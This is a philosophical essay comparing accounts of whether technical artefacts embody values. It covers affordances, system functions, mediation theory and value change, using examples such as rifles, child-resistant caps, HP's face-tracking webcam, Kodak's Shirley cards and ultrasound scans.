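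The fourth step is false as Klenk states it. He defines a response-dependent property as any property that depends on a thing's attributes and its context. A dyke's weight fits this definition, since it depends on the dyke's mass and the local gravity, but it is not a value. Klenk defends the weaker claim that such properties can be valuable, and he leaves open what values are. With this correction, the argument shows at most that artefacts have some valuable properties.

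Klenk argues that an affordance can be valuable for its own sake by comparing it to a disposition, such as the tendency to tell the truth. That tendency is useful, but it also seems good in itself, even in someone who never has to tell an awkward truth. Klenk thinks enabling comfort can likewise be good in itself, and enabling killing bad in itself, whether or not anyone uses the artefact that way.

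A defender of neutrality can reject this comparison. People admire truthfulness partly because it shows what a person cares about, and a rifle does not care about anything. If nobody could ever fire the rifle again, it is unclear what reason anyone would have to object to it. If the only reason to object is that somebody might get killed, then the rifle is bad as a means, which defenders of neutrality already accept.

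Even if the affordance is valuable for its own sake, the artefact may not be. Patience is a good quality, but it does not make a burglar a good person. Klenk considers the objection that the value belongs to the affordance, or to the action it enables, rather than to the artefact. He replies that the affordance is an objective property of the artefact. This explains how a rifle or a chair can have a valuable property, but it does not show that the property makes the whole object good or bad.

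### Making an action possible and making it likely

Klenk sometimes says that an affordance makes an action more likely, and sometimes that it only enables the action. He notes that these differ, since a paved road enables people to cycle without necessarily making them more likely to do so. His most careful statement is that an affordance makes an outcome more likely if the user is trying to bring it about.

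A simple formula shows the difference:

Probability of a killing = probability that someone tries × probability of success if they try

An artefact can enable killing by raising the probability that an attempt succeeds, whatever happens to the probability that someone tries. Suppose that ten people in a town try to kill someone each year, and two succeed. Then everyone gets a rifle, and the success rate rises from 20 to 80 per cent. If ten people still try, eight will succeed. But if fear of armed victims reduces the number of attempts to two, the town will average 1.6 killings a year, slightly fewer than before.

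These numbers are invented, and real towns may be very different, but the example shows that an artefact can make killing much easier without making it more common. The rifles in this town embody a serious disvalue if their value depends on what they enable, but not if it depends on what they make more likely.

An artefact or rule can also make an action more likely without making it newly possible. Tollon mentions that British workplace pensions began to enrol workers automatically unless they opted out. This gave no new ability to workers who could already have joined, but he reports that participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37 per cent.

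The choice between these two meanings also affects how Klenk's account treats unintended harm. He says that artefacts can embody values their designers never intended. People do not use a recommender system in order to end up in an echo chamber, so if an artefact affords only outcomes that its users are trying to bring about, the recommender does not afford echo chambers, however often it produces them. Klenk also suggests that affordances can include things that happen to people, which would cover echo chambers and Gibson's cliff. But falling off a cliff is not an ability, and his definition of embodied value refers to abilities.

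Swoboda and Lauwaert need the stronger meaning because they say critics of neutrality must show that an artefact's design makes certain results likely. A rifle may enable killing even if its owner is only ever likely to shoot at paper targets. The rifle would then count as bad on Klenk's definition, but it would not refute the version of neutrality that Swoboda and Lauwaert discuss.

Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, gives a third description, in which affordances make certain responses "natural". People can sit on a table, but a chair's shape, together with human bodies and customs, makes sitting the expected way to use it. A natural response is more than a possible one, but the description doesn't specify how likely it is. Klenk applies the idea to chatbots, which make it natural to treat their output as if a person had written it, and leaves open whether that affordance is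 valuable.

### What the account gains

Klenk's account avoids the problem of recovering designers' intentions. The makers of the two identical bottle caps had different aims, but in the same home both caps stop small children from getting at the medicine, so both embody safety. Likewise, an investigator can judge the bench without deciding which councillor's reason for the bars mattered most. To judge the Long Island bridges, historians would need to know whom the bridges kept from the beach, but they wouldn't need to know what Moses thought of those people.

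Identical objects can differ in value if their contexts differ. A child-resistant cap that protects a toddler in one home may keep a person with arthritis from taking a painkiller in another. It seems right that the caps differ in value, because people in the two homes have different reasons to welcome or object to them.

Klenk argues that nothing in principle prevents us from finding out what an artefact affords, though he does not claim that it is always easy. Heyndels similarly argues that researchers can identify unintended functions by studying how artefacts affect people.

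Klenk also says his account is compatible with the intentional account, because design intentions might give artefacts value as well. But he defines embodied value with "if and only if", so a design intention cannot give value to an artefact that affords nothing worth welcoming or opposing. To allow for a separate source of value, he would have to say "if" instead.

### The problem of too many values

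Klenk's account has to answer van de Poel's objection that, without intentions, artefacts embody too many values, as when a bread knife embodies killing.

Marchiori favours thinking about affordances, but her examples show that the many uses of an artefact are a serious problem for this view. She quotes a passage from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* about a towel, which a traveller can wrap round herself for warmth, use as a sail on a small raft, or wet and fight with. If every possible use gave the towel a value, it would embody violence as well as comfort. Marchiori concludes from the passage that artefacts always allow more than their designers want. Designers cannot remove a harmful affordance just by foreseeing it, though they can often limit the harm.

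Klenk replies that an artefact can embody values to different degrees. He mentions a comic film from 2008, *The Horribly Slow Murderer with the Extremely Inefficient Weapon*, in which a man spends years killing someone with a spoon. Klenk accepts that spoons afford killing, but only in absurd circumstances, so a spoon has much less negative value than an AK-47, if it has any. He proposes three questions for judging how much an affordance matters:

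| Question | AK-47 | Spoon |
|---|---|---|
| How many people would have the ability to kill with it? | Most adults, with a little instruction | Hardly anyone |
| How likely are they to succeed if they try, in normal circumstances? | Likely | Extremely unlikely |
| How normal are the circumstances in which this happens? | People often carry rifles near other people | The victim would have to fail to escape or get help for years |

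These answers explain why the rifle is worse than the spoon, but a hammer is a harder case. Heyndels quotes Noam Chomsky's remark that people can use a hammer to build a house or to crush someone's skull. Most adults could kill with a hammer, would have a fair chance of succeeding, and could do it in an ordinary room. On all three questions, the hammer is closer to the rifle than to the spoon.

Hammers seem harmless partly because hardly anyone tries to kill with them, but none of Klenk's questions is about how often people try. He could add such a question, but then an artefact's value would depend partly on what it makes likely, not only on what it enables. Or he could say that hammers embody some disvalue, but that their usefulness to builders outweighs it. That answer is coherent, but he would have to accept much of what van de Poel objects to.

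A later objection is that the questions can make an important affordance seem unimportant. Very few people can launch a nuclear weapon, and they would do so only in highly abnormal circumstances, so on two of the three questions the weapon resembles the spoon. Yet its ability to destroy a city matters more than anything else it does. Klenk could answer that even a rare ability to destroy a city matters a great deal because the result would be so bad. This is plausible, but it means investigators cannot dismiss an affordance just because people would use it only in abnormal circumstances.

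### What counts as normal

Klenk also considers an AK-47 launched into outer space, where no one will ever use it again. At first he says it still affords killing and so keeps whatever value that affordance has. He then suggests it plausibly loses its value, because empty space is not a relevant circumstance for judging a rifle.

This conclusion does not follow. If outer space is irrelevant, we should judge the rifle by what it enables people to do on Earth, and it remains bad. It stops being bad only if we judge it by its actual surroundings. By that standard, a speed bump on a racing track would also stop embodying traffic safety. People can therefore know everything about the rifle and still disagree about its value, because they have not agreed whether to judge it by its actual surroundings or by where people usually use rifles.

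"Normal" can also mean several things. If it means "usual", researchers can measure it, but they may overlook rare disasters. If it means "as the designers planned", the account again depends on the designers' intentions, although instructions for use are easier to find than the motives behind them. If it means "as people ought to behave", investigators must answer a moral question before they decide which affordances count. Klenk doubts that anyone can define "normal" or "relevant" without relying on value judgements, but he hopes people's practical understanding of these words will be enough.

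In many cases, people can recognise abnormal use without a definition of "normal". Murder with a spoon, for example, is clearly unusual. But people may disagree about who the normal users of the divided bench are. If they are people who sit for ten minutes, the bars may not inconvenience them, and an investigator could ignore people who have nowhere else to sleep. Klenk's definition lets the investigator consider those people separately, but someone still has to decide that they are relevant.

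Some of the opacity that Klenk finds in the intentional account therefore returns. But while a designer's motive can be lost for good if she dies without telling anyone, people who disagree about normal use can explain which users and conditions they have in mind and argue openly about that choice. If they still disagree, further tests of the artefact may not settle the matter.

### Meaningful affordances and their force

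Tollon supports Klenk's account but thinks it should cover users' psychology in more detail. Drawing on the philosopher Roy Dings, he distinguishes a meaningful affordance, which relates to a person's own concerns, from a mere possibility for action. One person may see a path through a forest as a way out, while another sees the same path as the way home. A cardboard box in the street affords picking up, but someone may also see it as something to recycle.

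Tollon also proposes grading affordances by their force, meaning how strongly they invite or demand an action. He says that an AK-47 and a handgun both afford lethal force, but that the AK-47 is more demanding because its designers made it as lethal as possible, while a small handgun is arguably only for self-defence. This argument relies on what the guns were designed for, although Tollon rejects the intentional account. He could instead cite the AK-47's greater power, but that would show only that it makes killing easier, not that it makes anyone want to kill.

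To show that, he would need psychological evidence. Psychologists use the term "weapons effect" for the idea that the mere presence of a weapon can make people more aggressive. If an AK-47 had a stronger weapons effect than a handgun, it would change what people try to do as well as what they can do.

Klenk could therefore use the idea of force to address the hammer example. A hammer makes killing possible but presumably does little to prompt anyone to kill. If an artefact's value depends partly on the force of its affordances, the hammer's disvalue may be very small.

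One objection to both refinements is that how meaningful or forceful an affordance is varies from user to user. Tollon acknowledges that a glass of water invites a thirsty person more strongly than someone who has just had a drink, but replies that it affords drinking to both, so the affordance itself is still objective. But if an artefact's value depends on how meaningful or forceful its affordances are, that value may still vary. A built path might have a special value for the woman who takes it home, and lose that value when she moves house. To discover this, an investigator would need to know about her life, which may be as hard as discovering what the path's designer intended.

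This is a greater problem for meaning than for force. Tollon connects force with tendencies that many people share, such as the biases that behavioural scientists study. Researchers can measure the effect of automatic pension enrolment on a large group without knowing why each worker stayed in. An account could use an affordance's average force for a particular group, though that average might differ for another group.

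### Measuring what an artefact affords

Klenk recommends that engineers use social science methods to measure which actions an artefact makes likely in a given context, and then use ethics to decide whether those actions are desirable. Since he distinguishes making an action likely from enabling it, engineers would need a different kind of measurement for each.

Testers could find out what a bottle cap enables by asking a hundred small children and a hundred adults to open it and counting how many succeed. They would have to study homes where people use the cap to find out what it makes likely. Parents might dislike the cap so much that they leave the bottle open, so even a cap that no child can open could make poisonings more common.

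The second kind of study also needs a comparison with what would happen without the artefact, which is hard to make for a machine such as the tomato harvester. Automatic pension enrolment is easier to study if researchers can compare similar workers before and after it starts.

Even with good measurements, testers have to make a moral judgement. Suppose a new medicine bottle cap keeps out 95 of a hundred children instead of 90, but also keeps out 30 elderly people instead of 10. The testers have to decide whether protecting five more children is worth making twenty more elderly people ask for help with their medicine.

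## The view that values arise from functions, systems and use

Klenk judges an artefact by what it enables people to do. Heyndels looks at its functions, which include the purposes designers and users have for it and some effects nobody planned. He can therefore agree with van de Poel and Kroes about the dyke and still condemn a product whose makers meant no harm.

### Functions, intended and unintended

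Heyndels combines two distinctions, the first of which is between two meanings of "function". A thing's aetiological function is the effect that explains why the thing exists. Pumping blood is the heart's aetiological function, because hearts evolved through natural selection for that effect. A part's system function is what it contributes to a larger whole, however it came to be there. A car battery helps a car carry people, and it may also help the company that employs the driver. The same effect can be a function in both senses, as pumping blood is.

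The second distinction separates intended functions from unintended ones. The intention can be a later user's as well as the designer's. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not want dynamite to kill people, but others have used it to do so. Heyndels counts killing among dynamite's intended functions if that use helps to explain why people kept making it. He also uses this point to explain how an artefact's values could change.

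Together, the two distinctions give four kinds of function:

| | Somebody intends it | Nobody intends it |
|---|---|---|
| **It explains why the artefact exists** | A dyke protects people from floods | A totem pole strengthens a tribe's sense of identity |
| **It contributes to a larger system** | A dyke controls floods together with ditches, canals and pumping stations | A webcam that does not follow dark-skinned faces adds to racial inequality |

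Totem poles have what the sociologist Robert Merton called a latent function, one that a community's members neither intend nor recognise. Members may carve the poles for other reasons, but the poles also hold the tribe together, which helps explain why the tribe still has them.

Heyndels argues that researchers can discover all these functions by ordinary empirical work. Historians study what designers wanted, as they did in the dispute over Robert Moses. Biologists since Darwin have identified functions in finches and other animals that nobody designed, so in principle researchers can discover functions that nobody intended. Anthropologists and sociologists similarly study the functions of religious objects.

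The totem pole shows how demanding this work can be. An anthropologist would have to show that the poles bring people together and that this effect helps keep the custom going. Asking the carvers would not be enough, since they are unaware of the effect. Finding villages where the poles had stopped bringing people together, and checking whether carving then died out, would help. If no such villages existed, the anthropologist might know that the poles unite the tribe without knowing whether that is why the custom survives.

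### From functions to values

The step from functions to values needs more defence. For intended functions, Heyndels relies on the fact that people can approve or disapprove of intentions. A dyke embodies a good value because its builders had a good purpose and people mostly use it for that purpose. To identify the value, an investigator would need evidence of the builders' purpose and of how people use the dyke. But "mostly" is hard to apply to dynamite. Even if nearly all of it went off in quarries, a few explosions in crowded markets might matter more than the rest.

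Unintended functions cannot be judged by their purpose, because they have none. Heyndels appeals to fairness instead, but unequal results are not always unfair. A child-resistant bottle cap works for adults and not for small children, and no one thinks this is unfair to the children. To conclude that an artefact is unfair, an investigator also needs a moral premise about which differences people should not have to accept.

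No experiment could establish that premise. Heyndels nearly acknowledges this when he says that research on these functions requires "sensitivity to, and awareness of" persistent inequalities.

Pitt could reply that the value then comes from the investigator. But an inspector who calls a lift unsafe also relies on a standard that people chose, and whether the lift meets it still depends on its cables and brakes. So the need for a moral premise does not make the result a matter of taste, though the result is only as secure as the premise. Nearly everyone accepts that a product should work for customers of every skin colour. Far fewer would agree on whether a machine that puts farm workers out of work is unjust, even if they agreed on how many jobs it eliminated.

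### The webcam that followed one face

In 2009, employees of an electronics shop filmed the webcam on a Hewlett-Packard (HP) computer, which HP had advertised as able to follow the user's face. The Christian Science Monitor's *HP's 'racist' webcam* describes how the camera stayed in its default position while a Black man moved in front of it, then panned and zoomed to follow a white woman.

HP replied that the software relied on contrast between a person's eyes and the upper cheeks and nose, and that it might fail without enough light from the front. IBTimes' *HP: Our PC webcams are not racist* also quotes the company as saying that it wanted a high-quality product for all its customers, "who are ethnically diverse". If HP did want this, the intentional account implies that the webcam does not embody unfairness.

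A journalist then tried the software on an HP laptop with two colleagues, one white and one Black, and reported the results in Laptop Mag's *HP Face Tracking Software Not Racist, Just Contrast Challenged*. With the backlight correction setting at its highest level, the software followed all three, although the picture looked washed out. With the setting off, it still followed the journalist and the white colleague, but not the Black colleague.

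The article concluded that the bias came from the lighting and was not racial. The test supports HP's explanation of how the failure happened. But it also confirms the complaint, because with the correction off the software worked for two people and not for the third, even if contrast explains why it treated their faces differently.

Three people and one laptop are too few to show how large the difference was. To measure it, researchers would need to film many people with different skin tones, in the kinds of rooms where people use computers, with the laptop's default settings. They could do this without knowing HP's motives.

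They could not learn from such a test how the problem arose. Laptop Mag asked how many of the software's testers were dark-skinned, and suggested that another company had probably written it. Miller thinks such failures may reveal makers' tacit racist judgements about what their users need. But the video would look the same whether the team had considered dark-skinned users unimportant, had not thought of them, or had tested the software on them only under bright lights.

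This uncertainty need not matter to Heyndels, since an unintended function does not depend on what the team thought. But he also says that the values in artefacts ultimately derive from intentional action or a "culpable lack of awareness" of inequality. If an unfair product must have culpable makers, investigators have to find out what the makers could reasonably have known. That is usually easier than discovering a private motive. For example, it was common knowledge in 2009 that people have different skin tones. But it still requires some of the historical inquiry that the appeal to unintended functions seemed to avoid.

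It would be simpler to judge whether a technology is unfair separately from whether its makers are to blame. A webcam could be unfair to its users because of how it works, and its makers could be more or less to blame depending on what they knew.

### Film made for light skin

With colour film, no single part caused the harm. For decades, Kodak sent photo laboratories a picture of a light-skinned woman, which technicians called a Shirley card and used to adjust the colours of their prints. According to 99% Invisible's *Shirley Cards*, the first model was Shirley Page, a Kodak employee.

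The communication scholar Lorna Roth tells the history in ZUM's *A Matter of Skin* (2016). The cards often carried the word "normal". The film's chemistry also suited light skin better than dark. In school graduation photographs from the 1950s, dark-skinned children who shared a frame with light-skinned ones had no visible facial features, while the lighter children were overexposed. When photographers photographed each child separately and compensated for the film, the results were much better.

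The quality of a child's portrait therefore depended on the film, the card, the laboratory, the photographer's skill and who else was in the picture. Philosophers call this combination of artefacts, people and rules a sociotechnical system. The card was just a picture of a woman, but it contributed to the harm because technicians used her skin as the standard for everybody else's. An investigator would have to watch the technicians work to identify the card's function, and could not learn it by examining the card or chemically analysing the film.

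Parents complained about the school photographs, but Kodak executives told Roth that the company widened the film's range of browns in the 1960s and 1970s because of chocolate and furniture makers. A chocolate company could not show the difference between milk and dark chocolate in its advertisements, and furniture makers said their wood looked wrong.

The improved film is a difficult case for the intentional account. On that account, if Kodak changed the film to photograph chocolate and furniture better, the film did not embody fairness to dark-skinned people, even though their photographs improved. On Heyndels's approach, the improvement could count in the film's favour as an unintended contribution to a fairer system.

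Kodak's later motives are less clear. It wanted to sell more film around the world, and one of its managers said a 1990s film could photograph "the details of a dark horse in low light". Roth suspects this was a coded way of saying the film suited dark skin, and Time presents the same reading as fact. The phrase may show what Kodak wanted customers to understand, but it doesn't show why its chemists changed the film.

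In *Looking at Shirley, the Ultimate Norm*, Roth (2009) describes a light-skin bias "embedded" in colour film and digital cameras. In her essay for ZUM, she denies that technologies can be racist in themselves and suggests that their designers had little awareness of the problem. The two statements are compatible if bias means a difference in how well film records different skin tones, and racism means an attitude. Comparing photographs is enough to check for the difference but not for the attitude, which requires evidence about people.

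### When the users change

In 1996, Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum distinguished three kinds of bias in computer systems. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, pre-existing bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias from technical constraints, and emergent bias from the context of use.

These categories for computer systems also fit film. Treating a white woman's skin as "normal" is pre-existing bias, because that idea was common long before anyone printed the card. The webcam's need for contrast is a technical constraint. If its developers tested it mainly on people like themselves, it also had a pre-existing bias, so one failure can belong to more than one category.

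Emergent bias can appear without any change to the artefact. Suppose a railway company installs a ticket machine with written instructions in a town where every adult can read them. Years later, a new factory attracts poor workers who do not know the language. They cannot use the machine, so they buy more expensive tickets on the train.

Heyndels could say that the machine has acquired a new system function. On Klenk's account, the important fact is that the machine does not give the new residents an ability it gives everyone else. On the intentional account, the machine has no new disvalue, since the designers wanted to sell tickets and still do.

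A defender of neutrality may ask why anyone should blame the machine when only the town changed. One answer is that the company could easily fix the problem by adding pictures. But putting a clerk at the station would also help, and that doesn't show that the unfairness lay in the lack of a clerk. The unfairness seems to depend on how the machine, the fares and the passengers fit together, so attributing it to the machine picks out one part of that arrangement.

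The three kinds of bias require different investigations. To find pre-existing bias, researchers have to learn which people the designers had in mind. They can find technical bias by testing the product on a wide range of users. To find emergent bias, they have to go back and see who uses the product now. An inspection at the factory could not have revealed the ticket machine's emergent bias, because the people it would exclude had not yet arrived.

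### How far a system reaches

Basing values on system functions also risks attributing too many values to artefacts. Heyndels admits that the idea of a system function is extremely inclusive. A water bottle helps its owner to stay hydrated, and presumably also contributes a little to the owner's family, sports club and employer, and to the global economy. If contributing to a harmful system were enough for an artefact to embody that system's values, a racist landlord's water bottle would embody racial discrimination.

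Heyndels does not say where to stop. One could set a limit by asking whether replacing the artefact with an ordinary alternative would reduce the harm. A different bottle would not change how the landlord treats his tenants, but a different film would have given dark-skinned children better portraits.

Whether Kodak's film served dark-skinned families well depends on the alternative it is compared with. It gave them some photographs they could keep, which they would not have had without film, but it served them badly compared with a film that recorded all skin tones equally well. The second comparison seems more relevant to fairness, because light-skinned families already had film that suited them. But that is a moral reason for choosing it, and the comparison also assumes that Kodak could have made the better film at the time.

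Even with a suitable comparison, researchers may be unable to separate an artefact's contribution from that of everything around it. For example, it is easier to swap one film for another and compare the prints than to remove one webcam from a society and measure the change in inequality.

### Values in the relation between people and things

Mediation theorists go further and deny that researchers can study people and technologies as separate things with values of their own. The American philosopher Don Ihde developed the theory's basic ideas, and Verbeek applied them to ethics. In this theory, a technology in use helps shape how the world appears to a person and how the person acts in it.

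*Materializing Morality* (Verbeek, 2006) explains Ihde's view that instruments amplify some aspects of what people perceive and reduce others. An infrared camera shows whether a tree is healthy but hides most of what the naked eye sees in it. Verbeek finds a similar pattern in how people act, with artefacts inviting some actions and inhibiting others. A plastic coffee cup invites people to throw it away because it cannot survive many washes.

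Ihde uses "technological intentionality" to mean an instrument's active role, not its designer's intentions. In his view, this role takes shape in use and is not a fixed property of the instrument. One technology can have several stable uses, which he calls multistability. Verbeek says that inventors developed the telephone and the typewriter to help people who were hard of hearing or blind, but other users made them into general tools for communication and writing.

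In his most detailed example, Verbeek (2008) argues in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* that an ultrasound scan is not a neutral window into the womb. A fetus of eleven weeks is about 8.5 centimetres long, but on the screen it can look as big as a newborn. The image also shows it apart from its mother's body, as if floating in space. These features encourage parents to see the fetus as a separate person and a possible patient.

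The scan can therefore influence a decision about abortion in either direction. Parents may be less willing to end the pregnancy if they feel attached to the person on the screen, or more willing if they learn of a likely disability. Verbeek also describes the choice parents face after an early scan, which gives only a probability of Down's syndrome. The test that could give a definite answer carries about a 1 in 250 risk of miscarriage, so parents have to decide whether certainty is worth that risk.

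On this theory, respect for life and the prevention of suffering each become important to particular parents as they look at a particular image, in a country with certain laws and customs. It would therefore be a mistake to ask whether the scanner itself embodies either value. Verbeek says that moral intentions belong to people and technologies in combination.

Circumstances can change what the same image means. A scan may mean something different to a parent who asked for a first picture of a baby than to a woman required by law to look at it. Verbeek explains that clinics in the Netherlands offered scans as a routine part of pregnancy. *Seeing, Feeling, Doing* examines laws elsewhere that require women to see images of the fetus before an abortion, and argues that these laws press women to recognise the fetus as a being for whom they are responsible.

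Kudina (2023), in *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology*, extends mediation theory from people's decisions to the meaning of values. Her examples include glass office doors, which reduce privacy, make employees feel watched and lead people to expect openness at work. If she is right, an investigator cannot simply check the door against a fixed idea of privacy, because working behind glass may change what people think privacy requires.

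Defenders of neutrality could accept part of this theory, because if values belong only to combinations of people and things, no artefact has a value by itself. This is close to what Pitt claims. But Pitt places the values in people, whereas Verbeek thinks that people's moral intentions also take shape through the things they use. Mediation theory therefore conflicts with both sides' description of the problem. It supports embodied values only if "embodied" no longer means that the value belongs to the artefact itself.

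On this view, researchers would have to study people using the technology in order to identify its values. They could watch consultations, compare how parents talk before and after a scan, and ask parents how they made their decisions. Kudina devotes a chapter to one suitable method, interpretative phenomenological analysis, in which researchers interview people in detail about how they make sense of an experience.

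Such interviews may miss some of the influence. People who use a tool skilfully usually attend to the task rather than the tool, as someone hammering watches the nail. It is also hard to know how the same parents would have thought without ultrasound, since even those who refuse a scan have a choice that parents did not have before the technology existed.

### Two experiences of carrying a gun

Verbeek has argued that a gun makes the person holding it a potential gunman. Miller, who regards his own work as a friendly addition to mediation theory, objects that people can experience the same technology in completely different ways. He carried an M-16 rifle for about three years of compulsory military service, in a non-combat role, and says it felt like carrying a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with the experience of Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx. Canada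 wrote that it "had been like becoming a superhero", and that he knew he would pull the trigger sooner or later if he kept carrying it.

Miller asks whose experience is more valid, and how people who have never carried a gun could judge. If the gun's value depends on how it feels, we may only be able to say that it felt powerful to Canada and dull to Miller.

Verbeek's supporters can answer by appealing to multistability. A soldier who carries a rifle under orders and a frightened teenager who carries a gun in a dangerous neighbourhood have different relations to their weapons, so the theory gives no reason to expect them to feel the same, and neither experience has to be the correct one. This answer is consistent, but it requires them to give up the general claim that guns turn people into potential gunmen. It also risks making the theory compatible with any experience, unless its supporters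 can say in advance which circumstances will produce which effects.

They could also reply that a gun can affect people without their noticing. Verbeek says that a gun can turn a wish to express anger into a killing. Miller may have been closer to this than he felt, since he may never have been angry enough while carrying the rifle to find out. But if people can be wrong about how a technology affects them, their descriptions of its effects are not enough to establish its values.

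Researchers would then need evidence about behaviour. They could compare how often the same teenagers get into fights on days when they carry a gun and days when they do not. Even this would be hard to interpret, because a teenager may carry a gun on the days when he already expects a fight.

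## Whether an embodied value can change

People often go on using an artefact long after its designers have died, and for purposes the designers never considered. Suppose engineers build a dyke in 1950 to keep a village safe. Forty years later, other engineers reclaim the land in front of it and build a new sea wall further out. The old dyke now stands among fields and mostly gives people pleasure, since the village children sledge down it in winter.

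Klenk argues that the intentional account cannot explain such a change. This objection is separate from his argument that design intentions are hard to discover, so it would apply even if the engineers had written down everything they intended.

### The original sin objection

Nobody can change a past intention, so Klenk concludes that, on the intentional account, an artefact gets its value when people create it and that value cannot change afterwards. He calls this the original sin objection, although it applies to good values as well as bad ones.

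The account allows an artefact to lose its value. If the dyke crumbles and can't hold back water, it no longer embodies safety. But the dyke cannot come to embody pleasure, because nobody designed it for pleasure. Klenk thinks a good artefact should be able to become a bad one, and vice versa.

Klenk also objects that, on this account, an artefact would keep its value in a world without people, because its value depends on intended rather than actual use. A defender could answer that the Mona Lisa would still be beautiful with nobody left to look at it. Klenk replies that this answer treats tools like paintings and ignores the plausible idea that a tool's value is related to how people use it. This part of the objection is weak, because his own account has a similar result. He says a rifle on an uninhabited planet affords shooting even if nobody ever fires it.

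### Graffiti, sermons and low-riders

Klenk's evidence that values do change comes from appropriation, in which users take up an artefact for purposes its designers did not have in mind. He describes three forms. In reinterpretation, people give an artefact a new meaning but alter it little or not at all, as with graffiti. In adaptation, they also depart from its intended use, as when people play religious sermons on portable cassette players. In reinvention, they change its meaning, its use and its physical structure. His example is the low-rider, a car that its owner rebuilds to ride close to the ground.

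These examples support the objection less well than they seem to. A woman who turns her car into a low-rider is also a designer, because she has something in mind when she fits the new parts. The intentional account can therefore say that the rebuilt car embodies the values she designed it for. The cassette player is a doubtful example because someone who plays a sermon on it puts in a tape and presses a button, just as the manufacturer intended. Graffiti may give a wall a new meaning, but Klenk does not say which moral value the wall gains or loses.

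The old dyke is a harder case, because nobody has rebuilt it and sledging is not a dyke's function. If its value has changed, the cause must be how people use it.

Sometimes, though, it seems right that later use cannot remove a value. Suppose a museum shows a death-camp furnace to schoolchildren for a century. This is a good use, and it lasts far longer than the camp's use of the furnace for murder. Many people would still say that visitors have reason to abhor the furnace itself, because of what its makers built it to do. A defender of the intentional account could therefore accept that some values are permanent and deny that this is a fault in the account.

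### Redesign by writing a new use plan

Van de Poel replies to the objection by treating an artefact as a physical object together with a use plan. He uses Vermaas and Houkes's distinction between three kinds of user. A passive user follows the designers' plan. An idiosyncratic user departs from it for her own purposes, without telling other users. An innovative user works out a new plan and communicates it to others. Van de Poel counts innovative use as redesign, even if the physical object stays the same, and thinks redesign can give an artefact a new value.

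On this view, the children do not change the dyke's value just by sledging down it. But if the council puts up a sign showing where and how to sledge safely, it has redesigned the dyke for recreation without changing its physical structure.

This is a good answer to the claim that values can never be replaced. Nobody can change what the engineers intended in 1950, but people can add to an artefact's history, as a mother adds to the history of a ring by wearing it. The council's intention in 1990 is as much a part of the dyke's history as the engineers' intention.

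But van de Poel and Kroes require that an artefact serve a value because somebody designed it for that value. The dyke is good for sledging mainly because the engineers gave it a long, even slope to withstand waves, and the council's sign did not create the slope. To say that the dyke now embodies pleasure, van de Poel would have to relax this requirement or argue that the slope and the new plan serve pleasure together.

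It is also unclear whether the same artefact has changed its value. If the use plan is part of what the artefact is, the council may have made a new artefact out of the old clay. In that case, the example would not answer Klenk's question, which was how one artefact could embody different values at different times.

A new use plan is at least easier to discover than a private motive, because it has to be communicated to other people. That usually leaves evidence, such as a posted sign, a leaflet or somebody who remembers it. The reason for the plan may still be unclear, since the council might have wanted to make children happier or to reduce lawsuits.

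### Counting the intentions of later users

Heyndels gives later users more influence, because he counts their intentions as well as the designer's. If the original function was bad but most later uses are good, he finds it plausible that the artefact comes to embody a different value, and the same applies in reverse. Users do not have to write a plan or tell anyone, so the dyke's value can change once people use it mostly for sledging, even if there is no sign saying so.

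This explains appropriation more simply than van de Poel's reply does, but it replaces the intentional account instead of defending it. Intentions still matter, but they need not be the designer's. If nearly everyone who owned a certain kind of bread knife used it for murder, Heyndels could say that the knife had come to embody a disvalue, though it would not on the original account.

It is also unclear which uses to count. Most cassette players may have played only music, while one player in a preacher's house has played only sermons. Sermons are then all of that player's uses but few of the uses of cassette players in general. The museum's furnace is a more serious problem, because in a simple count a century of school visits could outweigh the murders. Heyndels could give more weight to morally important uses, but he would then need a way to compare their importance.

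### What changes on the affordance account

If an artefact's value depends on what it enables people to do, the value can change when the users or their surroundings change. Klenk outlines this idea and leaves a full explanation for later work. His account easily explains how the old dyke loses the value of safety. Once the new sea wall protects the village, the dyke makes much less difference to whether people can live there.

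The sledging is harder to explain, because the dyke enabled people to sledge from the first winter after the engineers finished it. On Klenk's definition, the children therefore took advantage of a value that was already there. Similarly, cassette players enabled people to listen to sermons as soon as somebody recorded one. Klenk's account thus explains changes in an artefact's surroundings better than it explains appropriation, even though appropriation was his main evidence against the intentional account.

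He could answer that an affordance matters more when people use it in normal circumstances. The value of sledging would then grow as sledging on the dyke became normal. But this would make the dyke's value depend partly on how people use it, and he holds that neither an affordance nor the value it gives an artefact has to depend on anyone using that affordance.

### When what is good changes

In Klenk's other case, the artefact stays the same but what counts as good changes. Things are good because of their other features, and Klenk supposes that quite different features could come to make them good. A designer who aimed at today's good features had no intentions about the new ones, so the intentional account cannot explain how the artefact could become good in the new way.

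People have changed their minds about what the internet should keep, but this does not show that goodness itself has changed. According to Delft Design for Values' *How to Ensure that Changing Norms and Values Are Embedded* (2019), the original idea was to keep everything that people posted. Many people now want a right to be forgotten, which the system does not suit. But it may always have been bad to keep an embarrassing photograph for ever, and people may have needed experience to realise it.

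Klenk says he means a change in what is good, not in what people consider good. Van de Poel (2022) finds in *Understanding value change* that whether such a change is possible depends on what values are. If values are desires, they can change as desires do, though perhaps less often if only the desires of well-informed people count. Realists believe that values exist independently of anyone's mind, and most would find it hard to explain how values could change.

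Van de Poel illustrates the difference with the contraceptive pill, which reached the Netherlands around 1963. Dutch doctors had hesitated to prescribe earlier contraceptives, which were unreliable, because they did not want to contribute to the number of abortions. The pill was very reliable, and by 1976 about 40 per cent of Dutch women used it. Many people's personal attitudes to sex had already begun to change, and the pill helped to change the dominant morality. Van de Poel sees a change in people's views in this history, but nothing that would have changed which sexual behaviour was actually acceptable.

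He suggests understanding value change as a change in what people are justified in believing about value, for instance because of new evidence or experience. For designers, the practical result is similar, since a product that satisfies today's best understanding of privacy may not satisfy tomorrow's. But this makes Klenk's case less damaging to the intentional account. If only people's beliefs have changed, the artefact's value may have stayed the same, in which case the account has no change in value to explain.

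Even if goodness can change, it matters how general the designers' aim was. Suppose one team designed a health app to keep medical data secret, and another designed an identical app to respect privacy, whatever privacy might turn out to require. If privacy came to require that patients control their data, only the second team's aim would cover this. To tell which kind of aim a team had, an investigator would need to know its intentions in great detail.

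### Hard to identify and hard to change

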